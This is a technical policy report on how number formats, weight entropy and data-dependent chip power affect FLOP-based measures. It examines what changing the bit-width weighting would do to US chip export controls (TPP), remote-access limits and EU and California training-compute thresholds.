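A lossless compressor has to restore every bit of the original, so it can only remove what is predictable. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) describes DFloat11, which compresses language models stored in BF16 to about 70% of their size. Nearly all of the saving comes from the exponent, as the next table shows. Its approximate entropies are based on how often each value appears in the main matrices of several recent models.

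| Part of a BF16 number | Bits stored | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 | about 1 |
| Exponent | 8 | about 2.6 |
| Fraction | 7 | about 7 |
| Total | 16 | about 10.6 |

Later measurements agree closely. *ZipServ* (2026) reports exponent entropies of 2.57 to 2.74 bits for models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. *LCT* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.58 to 2.70 bits for the largest groups of parameters in NVIDIA's Nemotron-H-8B.

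The exponent is predictable because it records only a number's rough size. All numbers from 1 up to 2 share one exponent, and all numbers from 0.5 up to 1 share the next one down. BF16 has enough exponents for magnitudes from about 10⁻³⁸ to 10³⁸, but the parameters in one part of a model mostly have similar magnitudes. If they follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, they fall into these ranges:

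| Magnitude | Share of numbers |
|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 4.5% |
| 1 to 2 | 27.2% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 30.0% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 18.6% |
| 0.125 to 0.25 | 9.8% |
| below 0.125 | 9.9% |

The three most common exponents cover about 76% of the numbers. In the real models *ZipServ* examines, the top three cover more than 67% and the top seven more than 95%. Zhu and colleagues calculate an exponent entropy of 2.545 bits for the bell curve, slightly below what they measured. Making every parameter 1,000 times smaller would shift the exponents down by about ten but hardly change their entropy. The fraction records where a number lies within the range set by its exponent. Because the curve is fairly flat across most of these ranges, the fraction bits are close to random.

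Activations, the intermediate results a model calculates from its input, vary more. In Nemotron-H-8B, Zhu and colleagues measured exponent entropies from 0.63 to 3.91 bits across five groups of activations. The lowest entropy was in a layer that turns negative numbers into zeros, where 93% of the values were exactly zero. Even if the fraction bits of the nonzero values are random, a number in that layer carries only about 1.1 bits of information in its 16 bits of storage.

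Compression saves less space in narrower number formats. *Embedding Compression via Spherical Coordinates* (2026) cites exponent entropies of 2 to 3 bits for ECF8, a method for compressing FP8 models. According to *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026), ECF8 saves up to 26.9% of memory, which leaves about 5.8 bits per number. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) notes that the compressor ZipNN reduced models in low-bit formats only to 85% to 91% of their original size, and could not shrink models in the GGUF file format at all.

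Some redundancy remains even in 4-bit weights. *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* (2026) attributes it to a few values that are much more common than the rest. It also estimates that model weights often occupy two to six times as many bits as their information content requires. For BF16 and FP8, this gap is much larger than the other studies found. The sizes that working compressors reach are firmer evidence than this estimate.

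Replacing bit width with entropy would therefore change the relative weights of the formats only modestly. If the sign and fraction bits of an FP8 number are random and its exponent has 2 to 3 bits of entropy, the number has 6 to 7 bits of entropy in total. A BF16 parameter would then count 1.5 to 1.8 times as much as an FP8 one, compared with twice as much under TPP.

Lower entropy saves memory, but it doesn't make the arithmetic faster. An ordinary dense multiplier performs the same scheduled operations whatever the values, and needs its inputs in full format. Zhu and colleagues' software therefore restores the BF16 numbers before each matrix multiplication. When they trained a 162-million-parameter language model, compression reduced memory use by 24.6% but made each training step 7.2% longer.

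Compression can help more when chips exchange data. *ZipCCL* (2026) describes a method that stores each exponent in 3 bits during these transfers. Seven of the eight codes stand for the most common exponents, and the eighth marks any other exponent. This shortens most BF16 numbers from 16 bits to 11 and cuts total traffic by up to 31%.

### Power and bit flips

A digital circuit represents 0 and 1 as different voltages. Switching a wire between them takes energy, so a circuit uses more energy when its bits change often. Going from 6 (0110) to 7 (0111) flips one bit, while going from 7 to 8 (1000) flips four. Bhalachandra and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, point out that each of the A100's 3,456 FP64 multiply-accumulate units has 192 input bits, any of which can flip from one cycle to the next.

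Bit flips in some positions use more energy than flips in others because they set off longer chains of carries. *Layer-wise Weight Selection for Power-Efficient Neural Network Acceleration* (2025) uses this to estimate how much power individual weights require. It sorts running totals into 50 groups by the position of their highest 1 and the number of 1s they contain, then simulates the circuit as the totals move between groups.

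Bhalachandra and colleagues multiplied FP64 matrices of the same size on an A100, using either fixed or random values. With random values, the GPU drew 159 watts more, an increase of 67%, and its speed fell from 19.4 trillion to 18.6 trillion operations per second. Each operation on random data therefore took about 74% more energy. By comparison, doubling the bit width would add 100% under a linear rule.

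Gregersen, Patel and Choukse (2024), in *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*, tested which properties of the data affect a GPU's power use. They multiplied 2,048-by-2,048 matrices on an A100 with a 300-watt limit, using FP32, FP16, 8-bit integers, and FP16 on the chip's specialised matrix circuits. They averaged each result over ten sets of random inputs, with at least 10,000 multiplications per set. Changing the inputs changed power use by up to 38%.

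Some of the results fit an explanation based on entropy. Power use fell when Gregersen and colleagues drew the values from a small set, made the values' bits more alike or replaced some values with zeros. Widening the bell curve they drew the values from made little difference, as expected if widening mainly shifts the exponents.

However, sorting the numbers also reduced the power. Sorting doesn't change the values in a matrix, so the entropy of their distribution stays the same. But neighbouring numbers are more alike after sorting, and Gregersen and colleagues suspect that fewer bits flip as a result. Power therefore depends on the order in which values arrive, which the runtime data distribution doesn't capture. Adding zeros doesn't always reduce power. In fully sorted floating-point matrices, it raised the power at first, with a peak when 30% to 40% of the values were zero.

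Gregersen and colleagues repeated some of the tests on three other NVIDIA chips. The V100 and H100 showed the same trends as the A100, the chip used in the main tests, while the effects on the Quadro RTX 6000 were smaller. For the main tests, the researchers chose a matrix size that would not consistently push the A100 to its power limit. In those tests, the multiplications for any given format took the same time to within microseconds, whatever the inputs.

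### When power limits speed

On larger jobs, chips often reach their power limit and slow their clocks to stay within it. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Joule is FLOP*, show that the running time is then approximately

t ≈ E / P,

where E is the energy the job needs and P is the power limit. A job that needs 10 joules takes about 10 milliseconds on a chip limited to 1,000 watts. If the same job needed 9 joules, it would take about 9 milliseconds. The real gain is somewhat smaller because a faster clock needs a higher voltage, which raises the energy of each operation.

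Liu and colleagues tested this on a B200 by changing how a program moved its data. Compared with the best version in NVIDIA's library, their program took 0.6% more clock cycles but used 5.6% less energy and finished the matrix multiplication 5.2% faster. They did not vary the values in the matrices, but if predictable values save energy on a chip at its power limit, the same relationship implies that they also save time.

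Cornebize and Legrand (2019), in *DGEMM performance is data-dependent*, had already found this link on other processors. They filled FP64 matrices with random numbers that all ended in the same bits. As the numbers shared more bits, the clock speed rose and the multiplication took less time. Some processors did not show the effect.

Horace He's *Strangely, Matrix Multiplications Run Faster When Given "Predictable" Data!* (2024) runs the test on GPUs with a short script for the AI software PyTorch. The script times a matrix multiplication and calculates FLOP/s from that time and the matrix dimensions, counting the usual 2 operations per multiply-accumulate. All inputs of a given size therefore have the same operation count, so predictable data can raise the reported FLOP/s only by shortening the time.

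The effect also appears on the newer B300. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, came across it while comparing two ways of running a mixture-of-experts model. One seemed faster only because its test used leftover memory contents as weights. They then timed a single large BF16 multiplication and a group of eight smaller ones with the same total number of operations, changing only the weight values. The table's last column follows from the matrix sizes.

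| Weight values | Eight multiplications (milliseconds) | Single multiplication (milliseconds) | Speed of the single multiplication (trillion operations per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, bell curve | 31.1 | 24.7 | 1,423 |
| Random, uniform | 31.7 | 25.8 | 1,362 |
| Same magnitude, random sign | 26.0 | 24.2 | 1,456 |
| All the same number | 20.6 | 24.4 | 1,445 |
| All zeros | 18.9 | 19.4 | 1,811 |

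The single multiplication reached about 63% of the B300's peak BF16 rate with weights drawn from a bell curve and about 81% with zeros. A benchmark that fills its matrices with zeros can therefore make a chip look faster than it would be on a real model.

Entropy alone doesn't explain these times. A matrix of zeros and a matrix filled with some other constant both have zero entropy, but compared with the bell-curve case, the single multiplication took 21% less time with zeros and only 1.5% less with the other constant. It was even slightly slower with that constant than with random signs, which have 1 bit of entropy per weight.

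Tao and colleagues timed each case only five times and did not record the power or clock speed, so they can't confirm that the power limit caused the differences. In a separate test that varied the sizes of the matrices but not their values, they found that very large multiplications could push a B300 to its power limit and reduce its clock speed and throughput.

In these experiments, the same operations took less energy on predictable data and, on some chips, less time. None of the results suggests that the chips performed fewer operations. Anyone who reports a measured FLOP/s rating should therefore state what data the machine processed. TPP avoids this problem because it uses a theoretical peak.

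### Hardware that skips zeros

Some hardware performs fewer operations when its data contain zeros. The sparse rates in NVIDIA's specifications assume that the chip can do this. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) lists a peak FP16 rate of 1,671 trillion operations per second for the H200 NVL and notes that this figure assumes sparsity. The dense rate is half as high. Rubin's headline FP4 rate also assumes sparsity and is 43% above its dense rate.

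The advertised rates of these chips therefore depend on the data, but only on whether it contains zeros the hardware can skip. On chips that need two zeros in every group of four numbers, the positions of the zeros also matter. If the zeros were scattered independently in the layer where Zhu and colleagues found 93% zeros, about one group in 850 would still contain three or four nonzero numbers. The matrix would fail the requirement despite having far more than the 50% zeros the pattern needs, and an ordinary dense multiplication would process every zero.

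Researchers have designed more flexible hardware that processes a number one bit at a time. *BitShare* (2026) cites several "bit-serial" and related designs, including Stripes (2016), Bit-Pragmatic (2017) and BitL (2025). To multiply 13 by 11 (1011 in binary), a bit-serial circuit handles one row of the long multiplication at a time, adding a shifted copy of 13 for each 1 in 1011.

In Stripes, the time grows linearly with the number of bits in the format, as TPP assumes, so an 8-bit number takes eight steps and a 4-bit number takes four. Bit-Pragmatic also skips the zero bits, so the time depends on the value. Multiplying by an 8-bit weight of 64 (01000000) takes one step, 96 (01100000) takes two, and 127 (01111111) takes seven.

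Processing many numbers in parallel reduces the savings. A random 8-bit number has four 1s on average. But if a circuit processes 16 such numbers together and waits for the slowest, the group takes about 6.4 steps on average.

Even on this hardware, time depends on how many 1s the weights have in binary, not on their entropy. If every weight is 127, the entropy is zero, but each weight takes seven steps because 127 has seven 1s. Each weight takes only one step if the weights are equally likely to be 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128, even though their entropy is 3 bits.

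### Programs whose operation count depends on the data

A program can also perform a different number of operations on different inputs. For example, a program that tests whether a 64-bit number is prime can stop after one division if the number is even, but may need billions of divisions if it is prime.

*Counting Without Running* (Bolet, Georgakoudis and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models can predict a program's FLOP count from its code. Its benchmark, GPUFLOPBENCH, contains 577 kernels (functions that run on a GPU) from a collection of 445 programs. The team labelled each kernel's features by hand and used NVIDIA's profiler to count the FP32 and FP64 operations in its first run.

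They judged that the count can be determined from the code for 204 of the kernels but not for the other 373 (65%). The next table lists the features that prevent this, and a kernel can have several of them.

| Feature that hides the count | Kernels | Share of all 577 |
|---|---|---|
| Special mathematical functions, such as cosine | 231 | 40% |
| Branches that depend on the data | 191 | 33% |
| Floating-point division | 138 | 24% |
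| Calls to external libraries | 61 | 11% |
| Repeated expressions that the compiler calculates only once | 33 | 6% |

Only the branches necessarily involve the data. Division hides operations differently, because NVIDIA's compiler replaces each division with a rough guess and a series of corrections. To calculate 1/3 from a guess of 0.3, for example, a program can repeatedly replace the guess x with x × (2 − 3x). The first correction gives 0.3 × 1.1 = 0.33 and the second gives 0.33 × 1.01 = 0.3333. Each correction takes two multiplications and a subtraction, so a division that needs three corrections takes at least nine operations.

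Division can also mix bit widths, because an FP64 division on NVIDIA's chips includes an FP32 instruction. A program whose code uses only FP64 numbers may therefore perform operations of both widths. Of the 50 kernels that performed both FP32 and FP64 operations and had hidden counts, 48 contained a division. So the code alone is not always enough to weight operations by bit width, even if the data have no effect.

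GPUFLOPBENCH doesn't show how much the counts change with the data, because Bolet and colleagues profiled each kernel with one set of inputs. A branch may affect only a few operations, or none. Of the 191 kernels with data-dependent branches, 84 performed no floating-point operations in the profiled run. The 65% figure is also a poor estimate for GPU programs in general, because Bolet and colleagues didn't choose programs at random and created some of the simpler kernels by switching existing ones between FP32 and FP64.

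The large matrix multiplications in AI training are much more regular. For a model of a given size, the 6PD formula needs only the number of tokens, because the model performs almost the same operations on any text. This is also true of most mixture-of-experts models. Tao and colleagues give the example of a layer that sends each token to 4 of its 128 experts. The token's values determine which experts it uses, but not how many.

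A FLOP count can include operations on unused data. Tao and colleagues note that their system performs the full calculation for tokens that training will later ignore and for padding, the blank tokens that fill out short texts. Removing the padding would reduce the number of operations without changing what the model learns.

The amount of computation varies more when people use a trained model. The length of a language model's answer isn't fixed in advance, and each additional token takes about two FLOP per parameter. A 1,000-token answer therefore takes roughly ten times as many operations as a 100-token answer. An ordinary FLOP count already includes this difference, so accounting for it doesn't require a measure based on entropy.

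### Mutual information in a real AI workload

No one appears to have published a measurement of the mutual information between the inputs and outputs of the operations in a real AI workload. Hawkins and Vuduc illustrate their measure with 10 million pairs of random 8-bit integers and with theoretical examples. The compression studies come closest, but they measure the entropy of the weights and activations separately and don't examine their products.

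Their figures are enough for a rough upper limit. Suppose that a BF16 weight with 10.6 bits of entropy multiplies a value from the layer with 93% zeros:

1. Learning whether the product is zero provides about 0.36 bits.
2. The product is nonzero about 6.8% of the time. In those cases, the weight provides up to 10.6 bits and the activation up to about 11.
3. The total is at most 0.36 + 0.068 × 21.6, or about 1.8 bits.

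For the group of activations with the highest exponent entropy, the limit is about 10.6 + 11.9 = 22.5 bits. TPP counts 32 bits for each BF16 multiply-accumulate in both cases. Hawkins and Vuduc's measure could therefore give very different scores to two parts of the same model, even if they use the same format and perform the same number of operations.

This range comes from one model and four short texts. The limits also assume that the fraction bits are completely random and that different pairs of inputs never give the same product, so the true values are probably lower. A direct measurement would have to record the products while the model runs and compare their entropy with the time and energy the chip used.

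## What would change in export controls and compute thresholds?

Weighting bit width differently would leave most AI chips in the same order but move several across an export limit. It would matter more for laws that count operations in a training run, because a run that exceeds the EU's threshold today could fall well below it. Measured information would suit neither purpose, because regulators could not check it without access to the data inside a running program.

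### Five chips under three weights

The next table gives dense rates for five chips in trillions of operations per second. NVIDIA designed the H20 to comply with US export limits. It belongs to the Hopper generation of chips, which also includes the H100 and H200. Huawei's Ascend 910C was China's best AI chip in December 2025, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank.

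| Chip | FP4 | 8-bit | FP16 | TF32 | FP64 | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | – | 296 | 148 | 74 | 1 | 4.0 |
| Ascend 910C | – | about 1,500 | about 750 | – | – | about 3.2 |
| H200 | – | 1,979 | 989.5 | 494.5 | 67 | 4.8 |
| MI325X | – | 2,615 | 1,307 | 654 | 163 | 6.0 |
| B300 | 13,500 | 4,500 | 2,250 | 1,125 | 1.25 | 8.0 |

The rates come from NVIDIA's H200 page and B300 server specifications, AMD's datasheet for the MI325X and, for the H20, TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024*. The Ascend's figures follow from IFP's estimate that the H200 has about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than the Ascend. The Ascend's FP16 rate is assumed to be half its 8-bit rate, as is usual.

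To compare the three rules on one scale, we give a 16-bit operation its TPP weight of 16 under each. A flat rule would then give every operation a weight of 16, and a quadratic rule would give an operation on b-bit numbers a weight of b²/16, which is 1 for FP4, 4 for FP8, 16 for FP16 and 256 for FP64. Each chip's score is the highest that any of its formats produces, as under TPP.

TF32 complicates the quadratic rule because it could count as 32 bits or as the 19 bits that multiplication uses. The choice doesn't change these chips' TPP, since another format always scores at least as high. Under the quadratic rule, counting TF32 as 32 bits gives it 2.8 times the weight it would have at 19.

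| Chip | Flat | Linear (TPP) | Quadratic, TF32 as 32 bits | Quadratic, TF32 as 19 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 4,736 | 2,368 | 4,736 | 2,368 |
| Ascend 910C | about 24,000 | about 12,000 | at least 12,000 | about 12,000 |
| H200 | 31,664 | 15,832 | 31,648 | 17,152 |
| MI325X | 41,838 | 20,918 | 41,837 | 41,830 |
| B300 | 216,000 | 54,000 | 72,000 | 36,000 |

The chips rank in the same order in the first three columns, but the B300's lead over the H200 shrinks from 6.8 times under the flat rule to 3.4 under TPP and 2.3 under the quadratic rule. In the last column, the MI325X overtakes the B300 because AMD kept fast FP64 circuits and NVIDIA nearly removed them.

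Several chips would also cross a limit if the government changed the weight but kept the limits. The H20's TPP of 2,368 is just under 2,400, where entry 3A090 begins to cover chips of lower performance density. A flat rule, or a quadratic rule that counts TF32 as 32 bits, would double its score and bring it into the entry, though the government has since required a licence to export the H20 to China. The same two rules would put the H200 and the MI325X above 21,000, the limit below which the January 2026 policy allows case-by-case review. If the quadratic rule counted TF32 as 19 bits, the H200 would stay below that limit and the MI325X would score twice the limit, although the policy names the two chips together.

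A regulator that changed the weight would presumably change the limits too. Under the flat rule, any limit between about 42,000 and 216,000 would still allow the H200 and MI325X and exclude the B300. No limit could do that with the scores in the last column. AMD could also halve the MI325X's score in that column by capping FP64 at the 81.7 trillion operations per second of the chip's general-purpose circuits, which wouldn't slow any format that AI developers use.

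Chip makers do redesign products in this way. After the 2022 rule, NVIDIA sold China the A800 and H800, which were nearly identical to the A100 and H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming et al., 2026) notes that the H800 also had reduced FP64 performance. A quadratic rule would reward that kind of reduction.

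### Estimates of the gap between the United States and China

Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the TPP of the best NVIDIA chip available in the United States with that of the best one NVIDIA could export to restricted countries. Under the rules as of January 2025, the ratio was 23.6. It fell to 3.54 once the US government agreed in December 2025 to allow exports of the H200. These figures match the ratios of a B300's TPP to the H20's (56,000 / 2,368) and the H200's (56,000 / 15,832). The next table repeats the comparison with the rates given above.

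| Measure | B300 compared with H20 | B300 compared with H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Each chip's fastest format, unweighted | 45.6 | 6.8 |
| TPP | 22.8 | 3.4 |
| FP8 on both chips | 15.2 | 2.3 |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.0 | 1.7 |

The weight changes the size of the gap by up to a factor of three, but not how much the policy change narrowed it. The H200 is about 6.7 times as fast as the H20 in FP8, FP16 and TF32, so the gap in each of the first three rows shrinks by that factor. Memory bandwidth doesn't follow this pattern, because the H20 already had half the B300's bandwidth.

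These are gaps between single chips. IFP estimated the gap in total computing power, counting all the AI chips each country would obtain from 2026 production. With no US exports and no smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China. The low end assumes that US companies run their Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200 and B300) in FP8, and the high end assumes that they can use FP4. Switching from FP8 to FP4 triples a B300's counted computing power but adds nothing for chips without FP4 circuits.

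An earlier IFP estimate, measured in TPP, was 31 times. It falls between the two because TPP counts the B300's FP4 performance as 1.5 times its FP8 performance, instead of one or three times. IFP considers TPP misleading for comparing chip generations because it treats FP4 and FP8 speed as interchangeable once they are weighted by bit width. IFP used FP8 as its main measure because, in December 2025, it knew of no flagship model trained with FP4 arithmetic. NVIDIA's 2026 NVFP4 training run on 20 trillion tokens makes the upper part of the range more relevant now.

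The export decision affects IFP's estimate more than the format does, however. With unlimited H200 exports, the range falls to 1.3 to 4.0 times if US companies use FP8, and to 2.1 to 6.7 times if they use FP4. Switching from FP8 to FP4 changes the estimate by a factor of about two, while allowing the exports changes it by a factor of at least five.

The case for exporting a chip depends on how its performance is measured. IFP lists median rental prices of $22.58 for a server with eight H200s and $41.24 for one with eight B300s. At those prices, the H200 delivers 27% as many operations per dollar as a B300 running in FP4, and 54% as much TPP. If both chips run in FP8, the H200 delivers about 80% as many operations per dollar (IFP's own estimate for FP8 training, which includes networking and energy, is 70%). The H200 also has about 10% more memory bandwidth per dollar than the B300.

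Mixing bit widths also exaggerates progress over time. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise "Huang's law", named after NVIDIA's chief executive, for comparing 19 trillion FP16 operations per second on a 2016 chip with 20,000 trillion sparse FP4 operations on a 2024 one, a gain of about 1,000 times. Using the dense rate and weighting by width leaves

(10,000 × 4) / (19 × 16) ≈ 132 times.

By their own count, which keeps the formats separate, dense FP16 performance grew by 62% a year, compared with 138% under Huang's law.

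### How many chips fit under 12,000,000 TPP?

The November 2026 limit on remote access counts each chip at its highest total processing performance (TPP) across number formats, so it does not specify a format. TechPowerUp's *U.S. Cracks Down on China Renting AI GPUs Through Overseas Data Centers* converts the limit to roughly 750 H100s or 330 B200s.

| Chip | Format and rate assumed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Chips that fit under the limit |
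|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | FP8, 1,979 | 15,832 | 757 |
| MI325X | FP16, 1,307.4 | 20,918 | 573 |
| B300 | FP4, 13,500 | 54,000 | 222 |
| B300 | FP4, 14,000 | 56,000 | 214 |
| B300 | FP4, 15,000 (faster server version) | 60,000 | 200 |
| B300 | FP8 only, 4,500 | 36,000 | 333 |

It takes 758 H200s to exceed the limit, or 223 B300s at NVIDIA's rate for eight-chip servers. The last row is hypothetical, since the rule does not let an exporter ignore FP4, but it shows that a third of the B300's TPP comes from FP4, which a given customer may not use.

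As a result, two clusters just below the limit can differ considerably in what they offer a customer.

| | 757 H200s | 222 B300s |
|---|---|---|
| Peak in FP8 (operations per second) | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ |
| Peak in FP4 (operations per second) | – | 3.0 × 10¹⁸ |
| Total memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 3,634 | 1,776 |
| Days to perform 10²⁵ operations in FP8 | 155 | 232 |
| Days to perform 10²⁵ operations in FP4 | – | 77 |

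The times assume 50% utilisation. The H200s would be better for a customer that trains in FP8 or serves a model to a few users at a time, since serving speed then depends mainly on memory bandwidth. A customer that can train in FP4 would prefer the B300s, although the real speedup from FP4 training is smaller than the increase in peak rates.

On either cluster, a company could reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in less than eight months without triggering the licence requirement. The limit therefore slows the training of a large model but does not prevent it. Performing 10²⁶ operations would take more than four years on the H200s.

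### When ordinary processors exceed the limits

TPP can also cover chips that the government probably did not mean to control. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University examined more than 900 AI chips, including general-purpose processors (CPUs) with circuits for AI. It found that three of Tachyum's Prodigy processors and Tesla's D1 chip might need a full licence for export to China, and that 13 of Intel's Xeon server processors fell into the less restricted category.

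These processors reached the limits because their designers added circuits that multiply matrices. A CPU usually coordinates several AI chips, and running a model on the CPU itself avoids the delay of moving data to and from those chips. Some cloud companies already offer CPUs for running models. CSET expected the share of CPUs above the limits to grow.

Calculating a CPU's TPP involves a judgement that AI chips rarely require, because manufacturers seldom publish a CPU's operations per second. CSET multiplied the operations per core per cycle by the number of cores and the clock speed. But a CPU has a base clock and a faster boost clock, and CSET said the Bureau of Industry and Security had not specified which to use. Suppose a processor has 64 cores that each perform 2,048 8-bit operations per cycle. At a base clock of 1.9 GHz, its TPP is

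64 × 2,048 × 1.9 / 1,000 × 8 ≈ 1,992.

At a boost clock of 2.9 GHz it is about 3,041, above the 2,400 threshold. The rule refers to the highest rate "theoretically possible", which favours using the boost clock, and CSET used the boost speed for all cores where it could find one.

A flat weight would make this problem worse. The same processor would score 6,082 at its boost clock on the scale used above, which would put it in the most restricted category. Under any weight, designers can also easily avoid the controls by disabling the matrix circuits in chips for China. CSET notes that Intel disabled a set of instructions on an earlier processor, first through software and later physically.

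### Laws that count training operations

California's compute threshold, like the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, doesn't adjust for precision. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". The definition doesn't specify bit width, so as worded, a 4-bit operation and a 64-bit operation each count once.

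The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended US export controls to the weights (parameters) of certain advanced models that their developers keep private. The government never enforced the framework, and the November 2026 rule removed the control on weights, according to Morrison Foerster.

To see what a correction for width would do, take a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens. The 6PD formula gives

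6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which is above the EU threshold. A weighted count also needs a reference width, the width at which one operation counts as one. The last row assumes that the developer keeps 15% of the operations in BF16, as NVIDIA did with a similar share of its layers.

| Training format | Flat | Linear, 16-bit reference | Linear, 8-bit reference | Quadratic, 16-bit reference |
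|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| FP8 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| NVFP4 with 15% BF16 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 8.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 × 10²⁴ |

The NVFP4 run falls below the 10²⁵ threshold in every weighted column, and the FP8 run falls below it whenever the reference is 16 bits. With a 16-bit reference and a linear weight, a developer using the NVFP4 run's mixture of formats could perform about 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations before reaching the threshold.

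Whether that would be a correction or a loophole depends on what the threshold is meant to measure. The EU uses training compute as a sign of a model's capabilities. The published 4-bit runs came close to FP8 and BF16 in quality, so the three models in the table would probably have similar capabilities. A flat count treats them the same, but a law that exempted one of them because of its number format would not.

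Extrapolated to larger runs, Kim and colleagues' formula values a 4-bit operation at as little as 0.38 BF16 operations. If that extrapolation is right, a flat count overstates large FP4 runs, and a linear weight of 0.25 is more accurate than a weight of 1. But the value depends on the rounding method and the size of the run, so lawmakers could not set it as a constant.

Weighting operations by bit width would also affect rules based on ratios. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on the duties of a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 3 × 10²⁴ operations in BF16 and the modification takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ in FP8, the unweighted ratio is 40% and the company becomes a provider. Weighting lowers the ratio to 20%, so the company would no longer meet the threshold.

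If a threshold were meant to track cost or hardware use, however, there would be a case for weighting operations by bit width. An FP8 run needs about half the chip-hours of a BF16 run with the same number of operations and the same utilisation, and a linear weight would reflect this. Chip-hours would reflect it more directly, provided the law also specified the chip.

### What a regulator can check

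The possible measures differ in what a regulator needs to see and in how a company could distort them.

| Measure | Evidence needed | How a company could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | Datasheet, or a test of a sample chip | Disable a format or slow the clock |
| Total training operations | Model size and number of tokens, or chip-hours and utilisation | Leave out tokens or chip-hours |
| Total weighted by width | The same, plus the format of every operation | Report a narrow format for operations that ran in a wider one |
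| Measured information | Values recorded while the program runs | Choose the data, the layers or what counts as one operation |

If a company slows its chip to lower its TPP, a test can confirm that the chip is slower. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires that laboratories running the tests in the January 2026 rule have no financial interest in any party to the sale.

Weighting a training run's operations by bit width would require developers to disclose much more than the flat count does. A model labelled as 8-bit or 4-bit also performs wider operations, so a regulator would need the training software's settings for each layer. The regulator might also have to decide how to count shared scale factors and conversions between formats. An auditor could calculate the weighted count with access to the developer's records, but published figures would not be enough.

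Measured information would be far harder to check. At its peak FP16 rate, one H200 performs about 495 trillion multiply-accumulates per second. Recording each product in 4 bytes would produce nearly 2,000 terabytes per second, about 400 times the chip's memory bandwidth. An inspector would have to rely on samples, and the choice of samples could skew the result. A developer could lower the figure by offering a layer whose values are mostly zeros, and a chip maker could raise it by using random numbers.

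The samples would also contain the developer's most valuable secrets, because the inputs to a multiplication include the model's parameters. Samples taken while customers are using the model would include data derived from their text. Few companies would hand over such samples for a licence application.

Compute-channel capacity avoids these problems because it depends only on the hardware. But if the regulator used Hawkins and Vuduc's approximation, left out the running total and assumed 32-bit results, the highest score for each of the five chips above would equal its TPP, so switching to capacity would change nothing for them. A regulator can therefore use TPP as a rough capacity figure and leave measured information to researchers studying how well a format or circuit suits real data. Those researchers can publish their data and code, and no licence depends on their results.

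Some export rules already rely on facts that no datasheet contains. Under the November 2026 rule, a data centre operator must know who owns its customers. Morrison Foerster note that the licence requirement also applies when a data centre changes how it uses chips it already has. But customer records and contracts are ordinary evidence in export enforcement, unlike the distribution of values in a matrix.

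### Keeping TPP, adding limits or changing the weight

Under TPP, a manufacturer still gains little by withholding a format. If NVIDIA disabled FP8 on the H200, the chip's TPP would not change, whereas a flat score would fall by half. Even without FP4, the B300's TPP would remain far above 21,000.

TPP's main weakness in rating arithmetic is how it treats chips built for very narrow formats. A hypothetical chip that performs 5,200 trillion FP4 operations per second and is slow at everything else would have a TPP of 20,800, about the same as the MI325X's, but it would perform twice as many operations per second as the MI325X does in FP8. By Kim and colleagues' formula, an FP4 operation is worth 87% as much as an FP8 one in a small run and 44% as much in a large one, so the chip would be 74% more productive than the MI325X in the small run and 12% less productive in the large one. Nobody could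 design such a chip for the January 2026 policy, which covers only products that were already on sale in the United States, but a similar limit in the future could encourage someone to build one.

The same uncertainty makes changing the weight unattractive. TPP's figure of 50% lies between those two estimates. A more accurate weight would have to vary, so manufacturers would no longer know in advance whether a design would exceed a limit.

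Memory is a larger omission. The H20 has 15% of the H200's TPP but 83% of its memory bandwidth. For a 70-gigabyte model, the time needed to read the parameters limits a single user to about 57 tokens per second on the H20 and about 69 on the H200.

A bandwidth limit can be combined with a compute limit in two ways. If a chip needs a licence when it exceeds either limit, fast memory alone can trigger the requirement, as it would have for the H20 under a limit below 4 terabytes per second. If a chip needs a licence only when it exceeds both, most CPUs would be exempt, because few of them use the high-bandwidth memory found in AI chips. But designers could then avoid the requirement by cutting bandwidth, much as NVIDIA cut the transfer rate of the A800. The January 2026 policy takes the first, stricter approach.

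Adding limits on the speed of a chip's connections to other chips and the capacity of its built-in memory would not require much new evidence. The Bureau of Industry and Security set no limit on either, but applicants under that policy already have to report both, and the laboratory has to confirm them.

Limits on individual chips have less effect when a buyer can connect more chips. IFP argues that performance per dollar is what matters for a cluster, and that US and Chinese laboratories could build equally fast FP8 training clusters if the Chinese laboratories paid about 50% more for H200s. On that view, the number of chips the government allows matters more than how it weights each operation. The 12,000,000 TPP limit addresses quantity directly, but there is no equivalent limit for memory.
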